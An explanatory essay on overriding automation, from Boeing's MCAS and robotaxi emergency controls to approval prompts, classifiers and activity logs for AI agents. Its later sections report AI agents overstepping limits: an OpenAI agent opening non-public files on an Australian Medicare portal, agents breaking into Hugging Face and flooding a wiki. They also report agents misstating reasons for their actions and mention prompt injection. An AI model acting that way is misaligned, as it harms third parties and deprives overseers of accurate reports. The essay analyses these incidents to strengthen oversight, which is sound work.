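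The accident crew could reach the same switches and had full authority to use them, but they had no reason to choose them from among all the controls in the cockpit. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee, describes MCAS as an undisclosed system and finds that an incomplete record of the previous flight's problems left the fault unrepaired. The committee concluded that nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly to such a malfunction, according to AP's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance* (2019).

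An alert that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed might have helped. It would have pointed the crew to the faulty sensor, though not to the cut-out switches. Boeing meant the alert to be standard, but the software tied it to an optional display, so it didn't work on most of the fleet. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* found that Boeing learned of this in 2017, postponed the fix and didn't inform the FAA until after the Lion Air crash.

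Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the stabiliser and act immediately. It also assumed that if the movement continued, they would treat it as a runaway stabiliser, a known fault, and follow a memorised procedure that included using the cut-out switches. Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but left out the shaking column and the speed and altitude warnings that a faulty sensor would set off along with the stabiliser movement. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once might affect pilots' responses.

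The House committee reports that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, but one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. MCAS's first movement on the Lion Air flight lasted ten seconds, so a pilot that slow would have started to respond only after it had finished. An override can therefore pass a safety assessment because the assessment overestimates how quickly people will respond.

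Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered an expanded procedure that described the effects of a false sensor reading. The FAA told pilots to leave the cut-out switches in the cut-out position for the rest of the flight. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 faced the same kind of fault on 10 March 2019. MCAS lowered the nose twice, the crew discussed the cut-out switches, and the flight data are consistent with the crew having used them.

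This stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser in a position that pushed the nose down, so the captain had to keep pulling on the column to hold the aircraft level. The switches had also disconnected the electric control for correcting the stabiliser, so the pilots had to turn a wheel by hand. According to the preliminary report by Ethiopia's accident investigators, the first officer tried the wheel and said it wasn't working. The override failed because it didn't lead to a safe fallback state.

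About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric nose-up movements, which suggests that the motor was connected again. Five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose for the last time. If the pilots had switched the motor back on to raise the nose, they had no way to do so without also giving MCAS control of it. Separate switches for the automation and the electric control would have let them turn off MCAS and still use the motor themselves.

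A manufacturer couldn't rely on pilots to find the right response, because three crews dealt with the fault in three different ways and only one of them landed. Some people still blame the pilots, since the crew that landed, on the earlier Lion Air flight, kept control of the same aircraft. That flight does show that the cut-out switches could work. Boeing later redesigned MCAS so that it turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counter with the control column. The aircraft now depends much less on how fast its pilots can diagnose a fault.

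### Passengers and bystanders around driverless taxis

A passenger in a driverless taxi can ask the car to stop but generally has no brake to press. Waymo, which runs most of California's driverless taxis, gives riders a button that tells the car to find a suitable place to pull over. This is better than stopping abruptly in fast traffic, but a passenger who smells smoke may not want to wait. Passengers can also talk to the company's staff, and California has required such a link in driverless test vehicles since 2018.

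California's rules for autonomous vehicles distinguish two kinds of remote staff. A remote assistant gives the car information or a new goal, for example by confirming that it may go around a parked lorry, while a remote driver steers and brakes it. Both must be able to immobilise the car, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

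Bystanders have no official control over driverless cars. In 2023, activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise the cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Anyone could do this and it worked quickly, but it left the car standing in the road. A stop button on the outside of every taxi would have the same drawback, and a stranger could use it to trap a passenger. California has good reason to reserve the controls for emergency workers, but a pedestrian who sees a car heading for a fire hose then has to find one of them or call 911.

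For driverless taxis, the law in force gives emergency workers several ways to intervene. The text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026):

- They can phone the company, which must answer within 30 seconds.
- They can speak to a remote operator through a device on the car, also within 30 seconds.
- The remote operator must be able to immobilise the car, let an emergency worker move it, or move it as the worker directs.
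- If the car has an override system that lets someone on the spot move it, police and firefighters must get access to it in an emergency, as well as training.
- They can tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and it must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes.

The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction, so a car stuck in traffic may take much longer to leave. The state's regulations also require a visible sign that the automated system is engaged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). This reduces the risk of mode confusion among people who approach a car, such as a firefighter who mistakes a waiting car for one that is switched off.

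A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how remote help can fail. Traffic lights went out, and Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California Assembly. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor himself eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive. The 53-minute wait would have violated the 30-second rule for phone calls, but that rule didn't take effect until July 2026.

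A shared failure makes many cars need help at once. Suppose a remote assistant needs three minutes per car. If ten cars an hour ask for help at different times, one assistant can easily cope. If 600 cars stop within an hour because the traffic lights are out, the work takes 30 hours, so the company needs at least 30 assistants to finish within the hour. A company that staffs for ordinary days will therefore have too few assistants on the day the fire brigade most needs its help.

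A car's fallback state can also endanger someone. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a car run by Cruise, another driverless taxi company. The Cruise car stopped, then moved off and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise said in a recall notice that its software had mistaken the crash for a side collision and tried to pull over. Pulling over makes sense after many collisions because a stopped car may block traffic, but here the only safe response was to stay still. As with MCAS, the software acted on incorrect information about the situation, and the person in danger had no way to stop it.

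Conklin (2026) pointed out in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that existing law doesn't require companies to send anyone to the scene. From 1 July 2028, a new law, SB 1246, will require them to dispatch a technician immediately after a crash or a request from emergency workers, according to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). The technician must be able to drive or tow the car away. Companies will also have to maintain enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect at one time. The state has until the same date to set guidelines for how quickly technicians should arrive.

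Courts will be able to impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each commercial car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after a request for a technician. That is a long time for an ambulance to wait. But a company can also face a penalty of up to $5,000 if it doesn't dispatch the technician immediately.

The California Assembly's *SB 1246*, an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, describes a manual override in every commercial driverless vehicle. The final law instead lets a company run commercial cars without a steering wheel or other manual controls if its remote staff can put them in neutral, move them or switch them off. This suits a car designed without a driver's seat, but the override then depends on a network connection. The law excuses a slow remote response if a wider telecommunications failure has cut the car off. In an earthquake, emergency workers might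 have to wait for a technician or a tow truck, whereas a control inside the car would still work.

### Feeling in control

People may value a control even if it changes very little. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) paid people for accurate forecasts of outcomes such as students' scores on a standardised test. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. They were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even when the researchers severely restricted the adjustments.

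People who could adjust a forecast by only two percentile points were about as willing to use the model as people who could adjust it by five or ten. Being able to adjust the forecast also made people more satisfied with the process and more likely to think the model forecast better than they did. The researchers concluded that people wanted some control over the forecast, rather than a lot.

The slight control was useful in these experiments because the model forecast better than most participants. Those who used it did better, and the limit kept them from making its forecasts much worse. An employer whose staff ignore a good model might reasonably copy the design. But if the model is wrong about one student by 20 points, someone who can change the forecast by only two points can at best reduce the error to 18.

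The loan applicant's case shows how a bank could make its officers feel in control without letting them change the outcome. The wrongly recorded missed payment lowers her score from 4, which is enough for the loan, to 1. If the bank lets officers adjust a score by only one point, an officer who believes her can raise it to 2, but the software still refuses her. The officer may feel that the decision was partly theirs, and the bank can truthfully say that its staff can change scores.

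The bank can calculate how much control its officers have. A false missed payment lowers an applicant's score by three points, so it causes a wrongful refusal if the correct score is at least 4 but below 7. An officer who can add one point can reverse the refusal only if the correct score is at least 6. If the correct scores are evenly spread across that range, officers can reverse a third of these refusals, even with perfect judgment and unlimited time. If they could correct the false entry itself, they could reverse all of them. The bank could still cap adjustments that rest only on an officer's impression of the applicant, where the model may well be more accurate.

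Companies can test for this limit by creating a fault and having someone use the override. A taxi company, for example, could stop 50 cars at once on a closed track, have firefighters call for help, and time how long it takes to clear the road. Asking staff or customers whether they feel in control wouldn't reveal the limit.

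## Approving and interrupting AI agents

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent with a browser can spend its user's money, send messages in her name and change records on other people's websites. A stop button alone would give her little control, because many of these actions take less than a second.

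### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. The model receives a goal, plans a step and calls a tool, for instance to open a web page. It reads the tool's result before planning the next step. The loop ends when the model treats the task as finished or asks the user something, or when somebody stops it.

Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a flight to Lisbon and a hotel there from 12 to 14 May, for at most €600. The agent might need 60 actions to search, compare, fill in forms and pay. She can step in at six points:

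1. She sets permissions. The agent gets a card with a €600 limit and may read her calendar but not her email.
2. She approves a plan. The agent proposes a morning flight, and she asks for a later one because of a meeting that isn't in her calendar.
3. She answers approval prompts, which are the agent's requests for permission before it takes an action, such as paying the airline.
4. She watches a log, which shows that the agent has opened the same hotel's page nine times.
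5. She interrupts the agent and tells it to try another hotel.
6. She reviews the result, finds that the hotel booking starts a day late, and cancels it while cancellation is free.

When an AI agent shows a traveler its plan before booking, she can correct it without losing money because the agent hasn't paid for anything yet. But if the flight she approved sells out, the agent may book one that was never in the plan. A limit on the agent's card works even while she is asleep, unlike an interruption, which requires her to be watching at the right moment.

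Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 experienced developers how they oversee agents that write code. The developers set limits beforehand, drafted plans with the agent and reviewed the finished code, but they rarely watched the agent work. One found it easier to stop an agent, rewrite the instructions and start again, because the agent didn't get back on track after a correction.

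They took shortcuts when reviewing the agent's work. Many treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done, or took passing tests as proof that the code was right. A traveller relying on the plan in this way would read "hotel near the conference centre" and not check the address on the booking. Some reviewers skimmed the output. Others trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject, which the researchers see as a sign of automation bias.

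The researchers and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, and the interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers gave their agents fairly small tasks, which may explain why they saw little need to watch them. The study shows how some heavy users worked at the time, but not how many mistakes they missed.

### What "allow this action?" leaves out

Suppose the agent reaches the hotel's payment page and asks, "Allow the agent to submit this form?" The traveller can't answer sensibly without knowing whose authority the agent is using, what led it to this form, and whether she can undo the result. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources on this problem and argues that software should check an agent's authority each time it calls a tool, instead of relying on broad access granted at the start.

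The traveller lets the agent use her card and her logged-in accounts. If she gives it access to her email to find a loyalty number, it may also be able to send messages as her. An approval prompt that names only the action doesn't show how much access she is giving.

Users need to know what content prompted an agent's action because agents read text written by strangers. A web page can contain instructions that the model follows as if they came from the user, a problem known as prompt injection. If an agent is about to send a user's passport number to an address, the user needs to know whether they supplied the address or it came from a page the agent visited.

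A more useful prompt might look like this:

> Pay Hotel Example €210 with your card ending in 4417? This is for two nights, 12 to 14 May, as you asked. You have €260 left of your €600. The hotel's form asks for your passport number, which you have not agreed to share, so the agent has left that field blank. You can cancel for free until 6 pm on 10 May. After that you lose the full amount.

The amount, recipient and cancellation deadline should come directly from the booking data. If the model writes them, any mistake it has made about the booking will also appear in the approval prompt, and the traveller will approve something other than what happens.

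Even with good approval prompts, people can miss a problem that builds up over several actions. An agent might reserve three rooms at €200 each, and each request would look reasonable by itself. Surapani and colleagues list limiting such combined effects among the field's main unsolved problems. Showing the remaining budget helps people track spending, but personal data has no equally simple running total.

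### Asking about everything or only about some actions

Prompting for every action may not be the safest approach, even though it means nothing happens without the user's consent. The best available figures come from Anthropic, which has a product to promote. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts but reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans.

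Most of the commands were probably harmless, so the 97 per cent figure doesn't prove that people approve without reading. An experiment gives more direct evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

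Suppose three of the agent's 60 actions could do harm: the two payments and sending passport details. If the agent asks for approval of every action, it will probably reach the payments after more than 50 prompts. At the testers' rates, the traveller would then catch a bad payment about 5 per cent of the time. If it asks only about the three, she would catch one about 17 per cent of the time. Asking selectively would be better even if the software recognised only a third of the harmful actions, because 17 per cent of a third is more than 5 per cent.

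The traveller would still approve five out of six bad actions, so cutting the number of prompts isn't enough. She might do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. She might also do worse, because the dangerous commands the testers were shown were meant to be obvious, and a hotel in the wrong part of town isn't obvious.

The developer also has to decide which actions need the user's approval. Payments, messages to other people, disclosures of personal data and anything the user can't undo are reasonable candidates. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that 0.8 per cent of nearly a million agent actions were irreversible. Asking only about those would mean one request for every 125 actions. But the company's own model made that estimate, and almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where a programmer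 can usually restore an earlier version of a file. Irreversible actions may be more common in work such as booking travel, where many purchases are final.

Another option is to have software check each action. In August 2026 Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. A model called a classifier sorts actions into safe and risky ones, and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

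The classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same 1,053 dangerous commands given to the testers. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943. This suggests that human approval added almost nothing in this test.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in a post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe. But he points out that the classifier still missed 11 per cent, and he wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. For the traveller, that would mean giving the agent a prepaid card and no access to her email. These limits would protect her even if no one recognised a bad action. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems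 themselves.

The company also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A classifier that looks for danger also wouldn't detect that the traveller has a meeting on the morning of her flight. It could handle most security prompts, but she would still have to approve choices that depend on what she wants.

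### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

As people get used to an agent, they require approval less often and interrupt it more often. According to Anthropic's February figures, new users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. People with about ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5 per cent of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), and experienced users in around 9 per cent.

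Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when needed. It argues that governments shouldn't require approval of every action, because this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The experiment with the paid testers, published six months later, supports the argument about approvals but doesn't show that interruptions catch what approvals miss.

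The reasons people gave for interrupting agents don't show that they were actively monitoring them. Anthropic used its model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In the largest group, 32 per cent, people supplied missing technical context or corrected the agent. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but most of the common reasons were about finishing the work. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers rarely watched their agents, which also fits poorly with the idea of active monitoring, though the two groups of users may differ.

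The rise could also have other causes. Experienced users may set harder tasks that need more correction, and people who dislike the tool probably leave long before their 750th session. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If results can improve while people intervene less, the number of interruptions is a poor measure of the quality of oversight.

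Whether the change is an improvement depends mostly on what the agent can do before anyone reacts. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the user has moved from level 5, where the system waits for approval, to about level 7, where it acts and then informs her. If the agent spends ten minutes comparing hotels in the wrong city, she can interrupt it before it wastes more time. If it pays for a non-refundable room, she finds out only after the payment has gone through. Approving less and interrupting more therefore improves oversight of work she can undo but weakens it for payments and messages. These figures describe programmers, who mostly do work they can undo.

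Agents can also pause on their own to ask for clarification. On complex tasks, Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it. These pauses help a user who has looked away, but only if the model detects its own uncertainty, and an agent that has misread the dates for a booking will book the wrong night without asking.

A developer could compare the designs by planting mistakes, as airports plant fictional weapons. It could give 200 volunteers the Lisbon task with test money and have the agent choose a wrong date for each. Half would answer prompts, and half would have only a log and a stop button. The developer would then compare the share of wrong bookings that each group prevented or cancelled in time, rather than how often people clicked.

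### Activity logs

The traveller needs a log to find out what happened, although a log can't prevent a payment. For each action, it should record the time, the account the agent used, the page or message that led to the action, the result, and how to undo it. Australia's cyber security agency, ASD (2026), advises organisations to log agents' actions and their outcomes, set up alerts for unusual behaviour, and make sure people can halt an agent and reverse what it did where necessary.

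The software that runs the tools should write the log, because a model's account of its own work can be wrong. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent gave the wrong reason for its actions about 10 per cent of the time, and always sounded confident. The traveller also needs a short version, since few people will read all 60 entries. It could list the two payments, the one message and any departures from the plan, and link to the full log.

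### People who never chose the agent

The measures described so far help the person who uses the agent, but not bystanders such as the owner of the hotel in Lisbon. If the agent reserves four rooms while it compares prices and releases three of them the next day, she may have turned guests away in the meantime. She receives no approval prompt and can't see the log. She could block the agent from her website if she recognised it, but it may look like any other customer in her booking system.

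An Australian case shows how long someone in her position can go without knowing. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was using internally to research medical spending opened non-public files on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. Times are given in Canberra time. The agent reached the files on 19 June there, which was still 18 June in Greenwich Mean Time.

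| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4 to 5 am | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident after reviewing old agent runs | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Agency staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability | 88 |
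| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the company's delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems hadn't detected the agent.

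Albanese later called the breach minor, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. That may fairly describe what the agent did, but the agency couldn't start repairing the portal until it knew about the weakness, so someone malicious had nearly three months to find it too.

Labeling every request from the agent with OpenAI's name and a contact address might have helped. Staff at the portal could then have asked OpenAI about the requests the same day, but they would have had to notice them first, and they didn't. A label is more useful to a victim that has already detected an intrusion. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced on 16 July that autonomous AI had broken into its systems, but OpenAI didn't say that the agents were its own until nearly a week later, according to MyJoyOnline. With a reliable label, Hugging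 Face could have immediately asked OpenAI to shut the agents down.

A proper contact point would have saved days in Australia. OpenAI wrote to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and nobody saw the message for 35 and a half hours. The agency had a 24-hour security operations centre, and with an emergency address there, staff could have seen the email within minutes. A rule about whom to tell next could have shortened the nine days it took to reach the Prime Minister's office. HeadTopics reports that the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive about a week before the government received formal notice, so the two sides already had a way to reach each other.

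A notification deadline would have saved the most time, depending on when it started to run. If OpenAI had had 72 hours from the day it documented the incident, the agency would have known by 15 August, 26 days sooner. That deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the incident. Companies also need a duty to check logs regularly, because they can't report incidents they haven't found. With a weekly check and 72 hours to report, the email would have gone out by 29 June.

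Regular checks are difficult. OpenAI's review covered billions of test and training runs, so software would have to pick out the suspicious ones, and it would raise many false alarms. A company may also want to confirm what happened before it worries a government. It could send a two-line warning first and the details later, since an agency can inspect its own portal as soon as it knows which one to check.

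OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a disused German wiki. After researchers discovered them, the company acknowledged that it hadn't disclosed the episode (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*, 2026). It also said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). The researchers could reconstruct the posts because a wiki keeps a public history of every edit, but Services Australia had no comparable view of what OpenAI's agent had been doing.

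On 10 November 2026, the Australian government announced that companies with the most advanced AI models would have to report incidents to it rapidly, and that a new regulator would enforce this with significant penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). There was no draft law yet, and the government hadn't said which companies the rules would cover. HeadTopics adds that the reporting deadline was still unclear, and that companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. This protection gives companies a reason to report early, but it could also shield those that had been careless.

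The proposed rules would require notifying the government, which makes sense when the government owns the portal. A hotel owner would hear about an incident only if officials passed the report on. If a small travel company had built the agent that kept reserving her rooms, the rules might not apply, and she would have to work out from her booking records whose agent it was.
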